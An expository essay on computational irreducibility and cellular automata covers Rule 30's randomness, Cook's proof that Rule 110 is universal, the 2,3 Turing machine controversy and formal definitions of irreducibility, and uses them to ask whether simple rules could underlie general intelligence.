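# Computational irreducibility and whether simple rules can capture the complexity of general intelligence

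## Simple rules, and three meanings of complexity

A system is computationally irreducible if no method can find its later states with substantially less work than running it step by step. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software designer, introduced the idea in the 1980s while studying cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once under the same rule, and each cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its neighbours. Some have rules that fit on a single line yet produce patterns in which nobody has found an overall order. Wolfram based a general view of nature, science and minds on these automata. If he is right, a system as capable as a human mind might need only very simple rules, and people might still have no quick way to predict what it will do.

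### Rule 30

The usual example is Rule 30, which runs on an endless row of cells, each white (0) or black (1). Each step replaces the row with a new one, in which a cell's colour depends on its own previous colour and those of its left and right neighbours. Three cells of two colours can occur in eight combinations, so a table of eight entries specifies the whole rule.

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
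|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rule can also be written as a formula: new cell = left XOR (centre OR right). OR gives 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1. XOR, or "exclusive or", gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1.

Start with a single black cell. The white cell to its left has the neighbourhood 001, so it turns black. The black cell itself has 010 and stays black, and the cell to its right has 100 and turns black. Everywhere else the neighbourhood is 000 and nothing happens, which makes the second row 111. For the third row, the neighbourhoods that contain any black are, from left to right, 001, 011, 111, 110 and 100, and the table turns them into 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. Two more rounds of the same work give this:

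```
        1
      1 1 1
    1 1 0 0 1
  1 1 0 1 1 1 1
1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

In the rows so far, the centre column, which starts at the original black cell, is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. *Rule 30*, an entry in the online mathematics encyclopedia MathWorld, gives the next values as 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1. After a few hundred rows, the left side of the pattern shows regular diagonal stripes, and most of the rest looks like noise.

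### Numbering the rules, and Wolfram's four classes

The name comes from the bottom row of the table, 00011110, which as a binary number is 16 + 8 + 4 + 2, or 30. Each of the eight entries could be 0 or 1, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible tables. Wolfram's *More Cellular Automata* numbers them from 0 to 255 in this way, and he calls them the elementary rules. Many are the same rule with left and right or black and white swapped, which leaves 88 fundamentally different ones, by the count on Wolfram Science, the online home of his 2002 book.

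Wolfram found that most of the 256 rules produce simple patterns when started from one black cell. About two-thirds give a pattern that never grows beyond a fixed size, and many of the others give one that grows by repetition. About 14% produce something more complicated. In 24 of these rules the pattern is nested, meaning that each part resembles the whole. The remaining dozen or so, including Rule 30, produce complicated patterns that are not nested.

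A single black cell is a special starting row, so Wolfram also ran the rules from random rows and sorted the rules into four classes by their eventual behavior. Wolfram writes in *Four Classes of Behavior* that almost every starting row in class 1 leads to the same uniform state. Class 2 rules end in simple structures that stay put or repeat every few steps. Class 3, which includes Rule 30, looks random in many respects, though small triangles keep appearing. In class 4, fairly simple local structures move along the row and collide with very complicated results. Wolfram first sorted the rules by eye, from thousands of pictures, and says that more exact measurements later agreed closely with this sorting.

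Wolfram (1984), in *Universality and Complexity in Cellular Automata*, surveyed rules that depend only on how many cells in the neighbourhood are black, and found that random-looking behaviour was common. Class 3 rules, which produce this behaviour, made up a quarter of the rules with three-cell neighbourhoods and 73% of those with seven-cell neighbourhoods. The share in class 4 rose from none to 6%. He put no elementary rule in class 4 at the time, but researchers now put Rule 110 there.

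Wolfram began studying cellular automata in 1981, about thirty years after the field began. The mathematician John von Neumann had designed a two-dimensional automaton in 1952–53 to model biological self-reproduction, following a suggestion from his colleague Stanislaw Ulam. According to Wolfram's *History of cellular automata*, it had 29 colours, and von Neumann outlined a configuration of 200,000 cells that would copy itself. The Cambridge mathematician John Conway later found a far simpler two-dimensional rule, the Game of Life, which became famous when Martin Gardner described it in *Scientific American* in October 1970, as Fourmilab's *Cellular Automata Laboratory* recounts. Wolfram's first paper on cellular automata, in 1983, contained a small picture of Rule 30. By his own account in *My work on cellular automata*, he passed over it because he assumed that any randomness must come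 from a random starting row. By June 1984 he was giving talks about Rule 30, and a month or so later he first described computational irreducibility. He left the field in 1986 to develop the program Mathematica and returned with *A New Kind of Science* (2002), a book of nearly 1,200 pages that drew heavy criticism from established scientists. Much of this chronology relies on Wolfram's own account.

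### Algorithms, Turing machines and the halting problem

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that a person or machine can follow without judgement or luck. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing made this precise with an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine. It has an endless tape of squares, each holding a symbol, and a head that reads one square at a time. The head is always in one of a fixed number of states. For each pairing of state and symbol, a table of instructions gives the symbol to write on the square, the direction to move and the state to enter next. The machine halts if it reaches a pairing that the table marks as a stopping point.

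A Turing machine is crude, but with enough tape and time it can carry out any computation that any computer can. Some cellular automata can do the same, given a suitable starting row. Such systems are called universal, and they include Rule 110, a cellular automaton whose rule table has eight entries.

Turing also proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Running the program gives an answer only if it does stop. To see why no other method always works, suppose an algorithm H correctly classified every program and input as "halts" or "runs forever". A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it therefore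 does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D, and an algorithm that is always correct cannot exist.

A similar question for cellular automata is whether a given starting pattern will ever die out. In one example at Wolfram Science, a pattern dies out after 1,017 steps. Two others under the same rule were still going after 10 million steps, when they were 339,028 and 390,023 cells wide, and it was not known whether they would ever die out. In *Undecidability of CA Classification Schemes*, Culik and Yu proved that no algorithm can decide, for every cellular automaton, whether all its finite patterns eventually die out. A general procedure for sorting automata into classes would have to settle such questions, although people can still sort the 88 elementary rules by looking at them.

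These results concern unlimited time. Running Rule 30 for a trillion steps is guaranteed to give the colour of its centre cell at step one trillion. The only difficulty is the amount of computation this takes, and computational irreducibility is a claim about that amount.

### Three things people call complexity

Is Rule 30 complex? The answer depends on which of three quantities one has in mind.

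Description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages. Rule 30 has a very small description length. Its table takes eight bits, and a program that applies it to a row needs perhaps a dozen lines. Wolfram has published the first billion cells of the centre column, which fill about 125 megabytes. A program of a few hundred bytes can regenerate them, and specifying where to stop takes about 30 more bits.

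The second quantity is the work needed to reach step n. Each new row is wider than the last, so running Rule 30 directly to find the nth cell of the centre column takes on the order of n² cell updates, as Wolfram notes in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019). Finding the billionth cell this way takes about 10¹⁸ updates.

A rule with a short description does not always need this much computation. Rule 150 also has an eight-bit table, with the formula left XOR centre XOR right. In the column next to its centre, counting the starting row as the first, the nth cell is black if n written in binary ends in an odd number of zeros. One billion has 30 binary digits, the last nine of which are zeros, so we can work out by hand that the billionth cell is black. In arithmetic modulo 2, Rule 150 is p + q + r, where p, q and r are the left, centre and right cells, and Rule 30 is p + q + r + qr. They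 differ only in the term qr, but no one has found a comparable shortcut for Rule 30.

In his 1984 paper, Wolfram conjectured that a simple algorithm might give the cell values in class 3 cellular automata, and he attributed true unpredictability only to class 4. He now strongly suspects that Rule 30, a class 3 automaton, has no such shortcut, but this is still a conjecture.

The third quantity is apparent randomness, or how closely the output resembles a series of coin flips. Wolfram counted 500,025,038 black cells and 499,974,962 white cells in the first billion cells of Rule 30's centre column. The difference of 50,076 is consistent with a fair coin, which would typically give a difference of around 32,000 after a billion flips. Every possible block of up to 22 cells occurs in the column, and Wolfram found no significant departure from randomness in any statistical test he tried. Mathematica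 used Rule 30 to generate random numbers for years.

Part of the reason is that Rule 30 either flips the left neighbour's colour or leaves it alone. If the starting row is random, the left neighbour is equally likely to be black or white, and a possible flip doesn't change those odds. Every later cell therefore has an exactly even chance of being black, as *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) sets out. The argument doesn't apply to a starting row with a single black cell, because that row isn't random. Mathematicians have proved little about this case. Erica Jen showed in 1986 that no two columns can both end up repeating, and Condrey's *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) showed that no column settles permanently on one colour. It is still unknown whether the centre column eventually repeats a longer cycle.

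Setting a list of real coin flips beside the two rules shows how far the three quantities can come apart.

| A billion cells of | Description length | Work to find the billionth | Apparent randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 150, column next to the centre | Short program | Inspect 30 binary digits | Low |
| Rule 30, centre column | Short program | About 10¹⁸ updates by direct running | High |
| Recorded coin flips | About a billion bits | Look it up in the list | High |

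Much of the argument about simple rules and minds goes wrong by switching between the meanings of complexity in this table. "Simple rules produce complex behaviour" is true of Rule 30 if complexity means apparent randomness, and probably true if it means computational work. It is false if complexity means description length, because running a fixed program for longer adds little more to the description of its output than the few bits needed to state the number of steps. If a mind needs a great deal of specific information about its surroundings, a short rule with a blank starting row is unlikely to provide that information.

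### What would count as general intelligence

General intelligence here means the ability to solve problems and reach goals across many domains, including unfamiliar ones. The ability to compute anything computable is too weak a definition, because Rule 110, which is defined by an eight-entry table, has that ability, and so does a laptop with no software installed. A universal system does something useful only when given the right starting state, and all the difficulty may lie in specifying that state. A measure of how much complexity intelligence needs must therefore include the starting state as well as the rules.

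The definition includes unfamiliar problems, so a list of stored answers does not qualify, however long it is. It also mentions goals, so the ability depends on the world in which a system pursues them, and a system that does well in an orderly world might be helpless in a messier one.

The first question is whether simple rules suffice for general intelligence. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram argues that sophisticated computation does not need complicated underlying rules. He is right, but general intelligence, as defined above, requires more than computation.

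The number of rules in a system does not alone determine how easy it is to predict, understand or control. Rules 30 and 150 have tables of the same size, but Rule 150 can be predicted by hand with a shortcut, while no one has found a shortcut for Rule 30 in forty years. Wolfram nonetheless thinks that a model with sufficiently simple rules makes working designs and control devices more likely, even where the behaviour is complex.

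A final question is whether worlds with fully known rules represent real ones. Rule 30 is a bare example of a toy world, an artificial setting whose designer has specified everything in it, including goals in fuller cases. The eight entries in Rule 30's table are the whole rule. Wolfram's early work gives mixed evidence on whether such systems can model real ones. He took up cellular automata partly to model gases collapsing under their own gravity and partly to model neural networks. He writes that they proved "rather unsuitable" for both, although in 1985 he devised a practical scheme for simulating fluid flow with them.

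## How a very small rule can compute anything

Rule 110 can carry out any computation if it starts from a suitable row. The proof shows that patterns produced by the rule can simulate, step by step, a machine already known to be universal, so Rule 110 can compute anything that machine can. Testing computations one at a time could not prove this, because there are infinitely many. The method is easiest to follow in two dimensions, where Conway's Game of Life has room for patterns that work something like ordinary electronics.

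### Signals and gates in the Game of Life

In Life, each cell of a square grid is live or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell survives a step if two or three of its neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Most busy starting patterns soon become disordered, but a few change in a regular way. The most famous is the glider, a group of five live cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Another pattern, the glider gun, stays in place and produces a new glider every 30 steps.

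A stream of gliders can carry a signal, where a glider in its expected place means 1 and a gap means 0. If two streams, a and b, cross so that gliders that meet destroy each other, a glider from a gets through only where b has a gap, so the output is "a and not b". A gun supplies an unbroken stream of 1s, and crossing that stream with a gives "not a". Crossing a with "not b" gives "a and b", and NOT and AND together are enough to build any logic circuit.

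A computer also needs memory, and wires that can cross. In their book *Winning Ways*, Conway and his co-authors called what remained "just an engineering problem". *Selecting Continuous Life-Like Cellular Automata for Halting Unpredictability* (2022) reproduces the passage.

In *GOL in GOL in HOL*, Myreen and Carneiro (2025) built a circuit inside Life that simulates Life. Each simulated cell is a square of 3,150 by 3,150 real cells. A small loop stores whether the simulated cell is live. Wires carry that bit to the eight neighbouring squares, adders count the live neighbours, and a train of moving patterns circles the edge as a clock. They used the proof-checking program HOL4 to prove that a grid of these squares follows Conway's rule exactly.

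### Cyclic tag systems

Rule 110 has only a single row of cells, so a signal cannot go around anything in its way. Matthew Cook, who worked on the problem in the 1990s as Wolfram's assistant, set out to emulate a machine with much less wiring than a circuit. He invented this machine, called a cyclic tag system, for the proof.

The machine has a string of 0s and 1s and a fixed list of other strings, called appendants, which it uses in rotation. At each step it deletes the first symbol of the string. If that symbol was 1, it adds the current appendant to the end, and if it was 0, it adds nothing. Either way, it moves on to the next appendant. An example in *Cyclic tag system*, an article on Esolang, a wiki about unusual programming languages, has the appendants 011, 10 and 101 and starts from the string 1.

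| String | First symbol | Current appendant | Next string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 011 | 011 |
| 011 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| 11 | 1 | 101 | 1101 |
| 1101 | 1 | 011 | 101011 |
| 101011 | 1 | 10 | 0101110 |
| 0101110 | 0 | 101 | 101110 |

This is connected to Turing machines through an older device, the tag system, which the logician Emil Post studied in the 1920s and Marvin Minsky showed to be universal about forty years later. A tag system may have many different symbols. At each step, it deletes a fixed number of symbols from the front of its string and appends whatever its rules prescribe for the first one deleted.

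To imitate a tag system with k symbols, Cook writes symbol number i as k binary digits, all 0 except the ith. He makes the ith appendant the code for whatever the tag system adds when it reads symbol i. The machine moves to the next appendant with each digit it reads, so it reaches the single 1 exactly when the right appendant is current. The list ends with empty appendants, so the machine adds nothing for the symbols that the tag system deletes without reading.

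### Cook's proof for Rule 110

Under Rule 110, a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1, and every other cell stays the same.

Cook's construction takes place on a background, the "ether", that repeats every 14 cells. Here is one stretch of it, with the same cells one step later underneath:

```
1 0 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0
1 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 1
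```

The lower row is the upper row moved four cells to the left. Because the pattern repeats, the cells that drop off the left end reappear at the right. After seven steps the pattern has moved 28 cells, or two full repeats, so every cell has its original colour again.

Some disturbances in Rule 110's ether, called gliders, hold together and either move at a constant speed or stay in place. When two gliders meet, they may pass through each other, destroy each other or turn into something else, depending on their types and timing. Cook had to find collisions that would delete a symbol, test whether it was a 1, and add an appendant at the far end of the string.

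In his layout, the string sits in the middle of the row in reverse order, with its first symbol on the right. Each symbol is a group of four stationary gliders. Wolfram explains in *The rule 110 cellular automaton* that a 1 and a 0 use the same four gliders with different spacing. An endless series of gliders approaches from the right, moving four cells every 15 steps, and represents the list of appendants over and over. A group of gliders called a leader travels ahead of each appendant. Another endless series of gliders, called ossifiers, approaches from the left.

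Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) retrace the next steps in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*. A leader hits the first symbol and destroys it. If the symbol was 0, the collision releases a group of gliders that destroys the appendant behind the leader, and the next leader absorbs this group. If the symbol was 1, the collision releases a different group, which converts the appendant into a form that can pass through the rest of the string without disturbing it. Beyond the string, the appendant meets the ossifiers, and each set of four ossifiers turns one of its symbols into a stationary one. The appendant is now part of the string, and the next leader is already moving towards the new first symbol.

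An ossifier that arrives too early hits the string and ruins the computation, so the ossifiers must be far apart, and the system must not go too long without adding to the string. Each appendant's length must also be a multiple of six, or later collisions will not line up. Any cyclic tag system can meet this last condition if we add five 0s after every symbol and five empty appendants after every appendant. The original computation then takes place on every sixth step.

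Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that Rule 110 was universal. According to Wolfram's *Some Historical Notes*, Cook became convinced after a few months that nobody would ever prove it, but Wolfram insisted that he keep trying. Cook found the main elements of the proof in 1994, using design software he had written for Rule 110's gliders, and published it in 2004 as *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*. Wolfram had warned in 2002 that a few errors might remain in the proof's many details. Cotler and colleagues seem to have found one when they programmed the construction. Two empty appendants in a row produced the wrong collisions, and adding a second kind of short leader fixed this.

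Rule 110 never stops, so the end of a computation needs some other sign. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) gives a complete procedure for translating a Turing machine and its tape into a starting row. The sequence 01101001101000 eventually appears in the resulting pattern if and only if the Turing machine halts.

### What the encoding costs

The starting rows are large. Wolfram Science's *Initial conditions [for rule 110]* includes a program that generates them. One of its examples is a cyclic tag system whose string is a single 1 and which has four appendants, two empty and two six symbols long. Its starting row has a middle section of 34,717 cells, a block of 105,736 cells that repeats forever to the left, and a block of 95,404 cells that repeats forever to the right. Much of this is padding to keep the ossifiers from arriving early. The part that holds the string grows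 by only about 180 cells per symbol.

The slowdown was much worse at first. Cook originally translated Turing machines into tag systems, then into cyclic tag systems, and then into Rule 110, and the first translation caused the slowdown. A tag system processes its string from the front and stores very little as it goes, so it can't easily detect which symbols are next to each other. The translation that John Cocke and Minsky published in 1964 avoids this problem by treating the contents of the tape as a number and writing that number as a row of identical symbols. Ten binary digits can then take up about a thousand symbols, and thirty digits about a billion, so the length of each pass over the string grows exponentially with the number of digits.

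Turlough Neary and Damien Woods removed this slowdown in 2006 by simulating Turing machines directly on a cyclic tag system. They used the system's place in its list of appendants as memory. The code for each state of the Turing machine has a different length, so reading it leaves the system at a different place in the list. The appendant the system adds next therefore depends on both the state and the symbol on the tape, as a Turing machine's action does.

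Rule 110 is now known to simulate t steps of a Turing machine in time that grows no faster than t³ log t. *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) gives this bound and mentions an improvement to t² log t, which was unpublished at the time. When t is 1,000, t³ log t is about ten billion, before constant factors, while 2ᵗ has 302 digits. The polynomial bound also matters for whether Rule 110 has a shortcut, because a fast way of predicting Rule 110 would now also be a fast way of predicting other computations.

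Cook also translated a Turing machine into Rule 110, then translated the result into a second Turing machine that runs Rule 110. The second machine can be tiny because it only has to apply an eight-entry table, but the program on its tape is much larger than the original program.

### A six-entry machine and the argument over its tape

Researchers have usually shrunk the machine further by allowing more on the tape. In the standard setup, the tape is blank apart from a finite input. Minsky's universal machine of 1962 works this way with 7 states and 4 symbols, so its table has 28 entries, and later machines of this kind are somewhat smaller. If the tape may also carry a repeating pattern on each side, as Rule 110's starting row does, researchers call the machine "weakly" universal. In *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*, Neary and Woods (2011) list one of their own with 2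 states and 4 symbols. Its table has at most eight entries, and it works by running Rule 110.

Wolfram had a still smaller candidate, with 2 states and 3 symbols, which he had picked out from the 2,985,984 machines of that size.

| | Reads 0 | Reads 1 | Reads 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | Write 1, go right, enter B | Write 2, go left, stay in A | Write 1, go left, stay in A |
| State B | Write 2, go left, enter A | Write 2, go right, stay in B | Write 0, go right, enter A |

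In May 2007 Wolfram offered $25,000 to anyone who could determine whether the machine was universal. Alex Smith, a 20-year-old undergraduate in Birmingham, England, submitted a proof within seven weeks. That October, Wolfram announced in *The Prize Is Won; The Simplest Universal Turing Machine Is Proved* that Smith had won.

Smith, in *Universality of Wolfram's 2, 3 Turing Machine*, began by showing that the machine can run any cyclic tag system for any number of steps, given a tape prepared for that number. To let it run forever, he joined tapes for longer and longer runs end to end, making an infinite tape that never repeats. A fixed recipe extends the tape from a pattern that works for n steps to one that works for 2n. Smith argued that this recipe is too simple to be universal, so the machine must be doing the universal computation.

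Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued on a mailing list for the foundations of mathematics that this conclusion does not follow. A machine that can use only as much tape as its input fills is not universal, and neither is a simple counter. But if the counter keeps restarting the machine with one more cell of tape each time, the pair can carry out any computation. A simple method of preparing the tape therefore proves little about whether the machine that reads it is universal.

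Smith (2007), in *Simple Turing machines, Universality, Encodings, etc*, replied that Pratt's example supplies endless input to a machine that by definition receives only a finite amount. He also accepted that the answer depends on the definition of universal, and listed several definitions, roughly from strict to lenient. Rule 110 first qualifies under the sixth, which allows repeating patterns on both sides, and his own machine under the seventh.

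Pratt (2007) later wrote in *2,3 Turing machine proof controversy* that repeating patterns bothered him less, because a Turing machine with a few more states could write them itself. He still found Smith's non-repeating tape suspicious because it resembled a series of restarts. Clive Gifford (2007), in a post of the same name, pointed out that whoever prepares this tape must either complete infinitely many calculations before the machine starts or keep supplying new tape as it runs.

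Cotler and colleagues use an extreme case to show why such preparation matters. Their automaton only moves its row one cell to the left at each step. If someone has already worked out every stage of a computation and written the stages along the row, the automaton will move them past a fixed point in the right order. Without some limit on preparation, it would count as universal. They therefore require that the encoding take a limited amount of work and that any infinite background consist of repeating patterns. Rule 110 meets both requirements, and its encoding and decoding take only polynomial time. The definition is for cellular automata, but a tape like Smith's would not meet its requirements.

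Smith's result, eventually published in *Complex Systems*, volume 29, issue 1 (2020), therefore holds under his definition, which is generous. Rule 110 is much better evidence that a tiny rule can do the computing itself.

### From universal to intelligent

If some computation amounts to general intelligence, Rule 110 can run it, because Rule 110 is universal. A mind therefore doesn't have to rest on complicated basic rules. A computer based on a simple rule may also be easier to build. Wolfram suggests in *A New Kind of Science* that one or a few atoms might serve as a cell of something like Rule 110, while a chemical process could hardly assemble a conventional computer.

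But the starting row has to specify the computation. Wolfram notes that in Cook's construction the same processes go on inside the pattern whichever cyclic tag system it is running, and only the arrangement of incoming gliders differs. If one run of the rule sorts a list of names and another plays chess, they differ only because their starting rows do. A starting row for an intelligent program would have to contain that program, including any knowledge it started with.

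Suppose the shortest program that behaves in the desired way is K bits long. A description of a suitable starting row for Rule 110, together with a simulator for the rule and a decoder for its output, is also a program that behaves this way, so it must be at least K bits long. If the simulator and decoder take c bits, the description of the starting row must take at least K − c bits. The number c is the same for every program and is probably small. So if the shortest intelligent program were a gigabyte long, the starting row would need nearly a gigabyte of description, and using an eight-bit rule would save almost nothing.

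Universality doesn't guarantee other lifelike abilities either. Cotler and colleagues built a universal automaton in which no pattern, apart from trivial cases, can make endless copies of itself. Its computing elements halt when they meet or enter each other's regions, so they cannot combine to build anything. The automaton could still simulate a world full of replicators. Whether Rule 110 supports self-replication is an open question. Intelligence as defined here includes reaching goals in a world, so a program running in a row of cells would also need a way to receive information from that world and act on it.

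A defender of simple rules can reply that the universe may be like Rule 110. *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (Wolfram, 1985) treats physical laws as algorithms that transform initial data. If those laws amount to a short rule, then human brains came from a short rule and a starting state, and nobody had to write a brain into that state. This is a good reply to the claim that simple rules could never lead to intelligence without a programmer. How much more it shows depends on unknown facts about the universe. The early universe may have contained a great deal of detailed information, and if quantum events are truly random, they have been adding more ever since.

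Suppose instead that the starting state was simple and nothing since has been random. The whole history of the universe then has a short description, but a particular brain may not, because you still have to specify where and when to find it. The same difficulty arises with a machine Smith mentions, which needs no input and runs all possible cyclic tag systems in parallel. A short program can do this, and it will eventually start every possible program, including any intelligent one, but specifying which one is intelligent takes roughly as many bits as writing that program down.

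Natural selection is more efficient than trying every possibility because it builds on whatever has worked so far, but it still took billions of years on a planet full of organisms. A designer who hoped to repeat this with a short rule would need one that supports something like evolution from a simple start, and the computing power to run it long enough. Cook's proof does not show that Rule 110 is such a rule. His construction needs an elaborate pattern repeating forever on each side, and according to Esolang's *Rule 110*, nobody has shown that the rule is universal when it starts from a finite pattern.

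## When there is no shortcut: computational irreducibility

Rule 110 can run any program. In 1985 Wolfram based the idea of computational irreducibility on this kind of universality. He observed that much of theoretical physics consists of finding calculations that are shorter than the processes they describe. An astronomer with a formula for a planet's orbit can calculate the planet's position on a given date without following it through every day in between. Wolfram's explanation was that the astronomer can do more sophisticated computations than the planet can. But if a physical system can itself act as a universal computer, no computer is more sophisticated than the system, so people can find out what it will do only by simulating it or watching it.

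In his 2002 book, Wolfram says a little more cautiously that predicting an irreducible system takes "almost as many steps" of computation as the system itself. The "almost" matters because anyone can write a rule that carries out several steps of an automaton at once. That rule is more complicated than the original, so it may save no real work, and Wolfram treats such small savings as superficial. A real shortcut usually saves far more. In one of Wolfram's examples, 20 steps of one automaton give the outcome of a million steps of another.

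The 1985 argument has a gap because a universal system can carry out difficult computations but doesn't have to. For example, if Rule 110 starts from an all-white row, the row stays white forever. So universality means, at best, that no single shortcut works for all of a rule's starting rows, not that every run is irreducible. Wolfram also expected most class 3 automata, such as Rule 30, to be irreducible whether or not they are universal, but the argument doesn't support that claim.

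### A shortcut worked out in full

Under Rule 90, a cell's new colour is left XOR right, so it becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. A single black cell produces these rows:

```
        1
      1 0 1
    1 0 0 0 1
  1 0 1 0 1 0 1
1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1
```

Every second cell in each row is white. If we leave those cells out and call the starting row number 0, row t has t + 1 cells, which we can number from k = 0 at the left end to k = t at the right. Each of them depends on the two cells diagonally above it. Pascal's triangle has the same layout, except that each entry is the sum of the two above it:

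```
    1
   1 1
  1 2 1
 1 3 3 1
1 4 6 4 1
```

XOR checks whether the sum of two numbers is odd. Cell k of row t is therefore black exactly when entry k of row t in Pascal's triangle is odd. That entry is the binomial coefficient C(t, k), the number of ways to choose k things from t.

This isn't much of a shortcut yet, because binomial coefficients become enormous. The middle entry of row one million has over 300,000 digits. But we only need to know whether an entry is odd, and a little algebra makes that easy. The entries in row t are the coefficients of (1 + x)ᵗ. Now (1 + x)² = 1 + 2x + x², and if we ignore even coefficients this is just 1 + x². Squaring again gives (1 + x)⁴ = 1 + x⁴, and once more gives (1 + x)⁸ = 1 + x⁸. Row 12 is then

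(1 + x)¹² = (1 + x)⁸ (1 + x)⁴ = (1 + x⁸)(1 + x⁴) = 1 + x⁴ + x⁸ + x¹²

so the black cells in row 12 are numbers 0, 4, 8 and 12. Ordinary arithmetic agrees: C(12, 4) is 495, which is odd, and C(12, 2) is 66, which is even.

Since 12 is 8 + 4, the black cells in row 12 are at 0, 4, 8 and 12, the numbers we can make from 8, 4, both or neither. In general, cell k of row t is black exactly when every 1 in the binary form of k lines up with a 1 in the binary form of t. In binary, 12 is 1100 and 4 is 0100, so cell 4 is black. The number 2 is 0010, and its 1 lines up with a 0, so cell 2 is white. This test is a special case of a theorem by the nineteenth-century mathematician Édouard Lucas.

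One million has 20 binary digits, so the test takes 20 comparisons, while running Rule 90 for a million steps takes about a trillion cell updates. Doubling the number of steps adds one comparison to the test but quadruples the cell updates. In *Examples of reducible systems*, a note to his book, Wolfram gives a similar shortcut for Rules 60 and 188. He uses a second automaton, which starts with the binary digits of a cell's step and position and works out the cell's colour from them.

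Shortcuts can be hard to spot, so a system may look irreducible only because nobody has found the right way to write it down. In 2016 Andres Cicuttin conjectured a formula for the centre column of Rule 167. A language model proved it ten years later for $7 in *OEIS Open* (2026), a study of how many open conjectures about number sequences such models can settle. The white cells in Rule 167's pattern follow the odd entries of Pascal's triangle, and the centre cell is white only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn, 2013) describes how Reisinger and colleagues did the reverse, rewriting a game with predictable rules in an equivalent form that appeared to be irreducible.

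### Making the definition exact

"Almost as many steps" is too vague to support a proof. In *The Slowdown Theorem*, Gorard (2018) instead defines a computation as reducible if another machine of the same type gets the same result from the same input in fewer steps. This definition makes nearly every long computation with a short answer reducible because, as Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) point out in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, for any one input there is a machine that just prints the right answer. A useful definition must require one method that works at every step number n.

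Gorard's main argument resembles Turing's proof about the halting problem. If a physical system contains a computer, and someone has a program that predicts the system's final state before the system reaches it, the computer can run the same program and then steer the system into a different state. Gorard concludes that at least one system of this kind is irreducible. This is a reason to doubt that anyone could predict all such systems, but it doesn't show that an ordinary system such as Rule 30, which has no predictor built into it, is irreducible.

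Counting steps also makes irreducibility harder to define. A Turing machine can run faster by any constant factor, apart from the time it needs to read its input, if each symbol on its tape stands for a long block of the old symbols. A definition must therefore ignore constant factors. The number of steps also depends on the type of machine. Checking whether a string of length n reads the same in both directions takes on the order of n² steps on a machine with one tape, but only on the order of n on a machine with two. Some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them there is another that is much faster. Wolfram writes in *Speed-up theorems* that theorists discovered this in the mid-1960s. The known examples are artificial, and Zwirn limits his definition to functions that do have a fastest program, up to a constant factor.

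The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, complain that nobody has defined the difference between superficial and real reducibility. They call a system irreducible if no finite computation can predict its behaviour as time goes to infinity, a definition that doesn't depend on counting steps. They treat this as the same thing as undecidability, "for lack of a better choice". Every universal automaton qualifies, including the Game of Life and Rule 110, because predicting the eventual fate of all its patterns would solve the halting problem. Nobody has proved that Rule 30 qualifies.

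This definition is flawed because it ignores speed. Suppose a machine carries out a universal computation but does useful steps only at times 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, idling otherwise. Its state at time one million depends on just 20 useful steps, so there is an enormous shortcut, yet its eventual fate is still undecidable.

Zwirn and Delahaye tried to capture two intuitions, that reaching stage n of an irreducible system should take as long as running through all the earlier stages, and that there should be no way to avoid going through those stages. They start from a machine that, when given n, writes out f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n) in order. A function f is irreducible if every program that computes it does roughly the same. The program can write near-copies instead of the exact values, since storing every row of an automaton with black and white swapped, for example, is not a shortcut.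 But recovering each true value from its copy must take no more than about one stage's share of the total work.

In his 2013 revision, Zwirn calls a function strongly irreducible if this holds for every n, and simply irreducible if it holds for infinitely many n. The weaker definition covers functions like one that alternates between the values of a difficult function and the number 1, where half the values are trivial and the rest are as hard as before. He proves that no program can compute a strongly irreducible function more than a constant factor faster than the best machine that writes out every value.

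Nobody has proved that any particular system meets this definition. One of Zwirn's candidates takes a numbered list of patterns in the Game of Life and counts how many of the first n are still alive after n steps. Testing each pattern seems to be the only way to find out, but he has no proof. Ten years later, in *Explaining Emergence*, Zwirn (2023) wrote that the irreducibility of Rule 110 still remained to be shown.

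### What universality proves

Universality does rule out some shortcuts. The proof uses the time hierarchy theorem, roughly the result that computers can solve more problems with more time. For example, there are yes-or-no problems that some machine can solve in about n² log² n steps, where n is the length of the input, but that no machine can solve in n² steps. The same holds with n⁴ in place of n².

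Suppose a method could find the state of a universal machine after T steps in only √T steps, whatever its input. Take a problem that a program can solve in about n⁴ log² n steps but that no program can solve in n⁴. An efficient universal machine runs other programs with a slowdown of only about log n, so it solves this problem in slightly more than n⁴ steps. The prediction method would then give the answer in slightly more than n² steps. This is far less than n⁴, which is a contradiction, so the method cannot exist. With a tighter version of this argument, Zwirn and Delahaye conclude that no method can speed up a universal machine on all inputs by much more than a factor of log² n.

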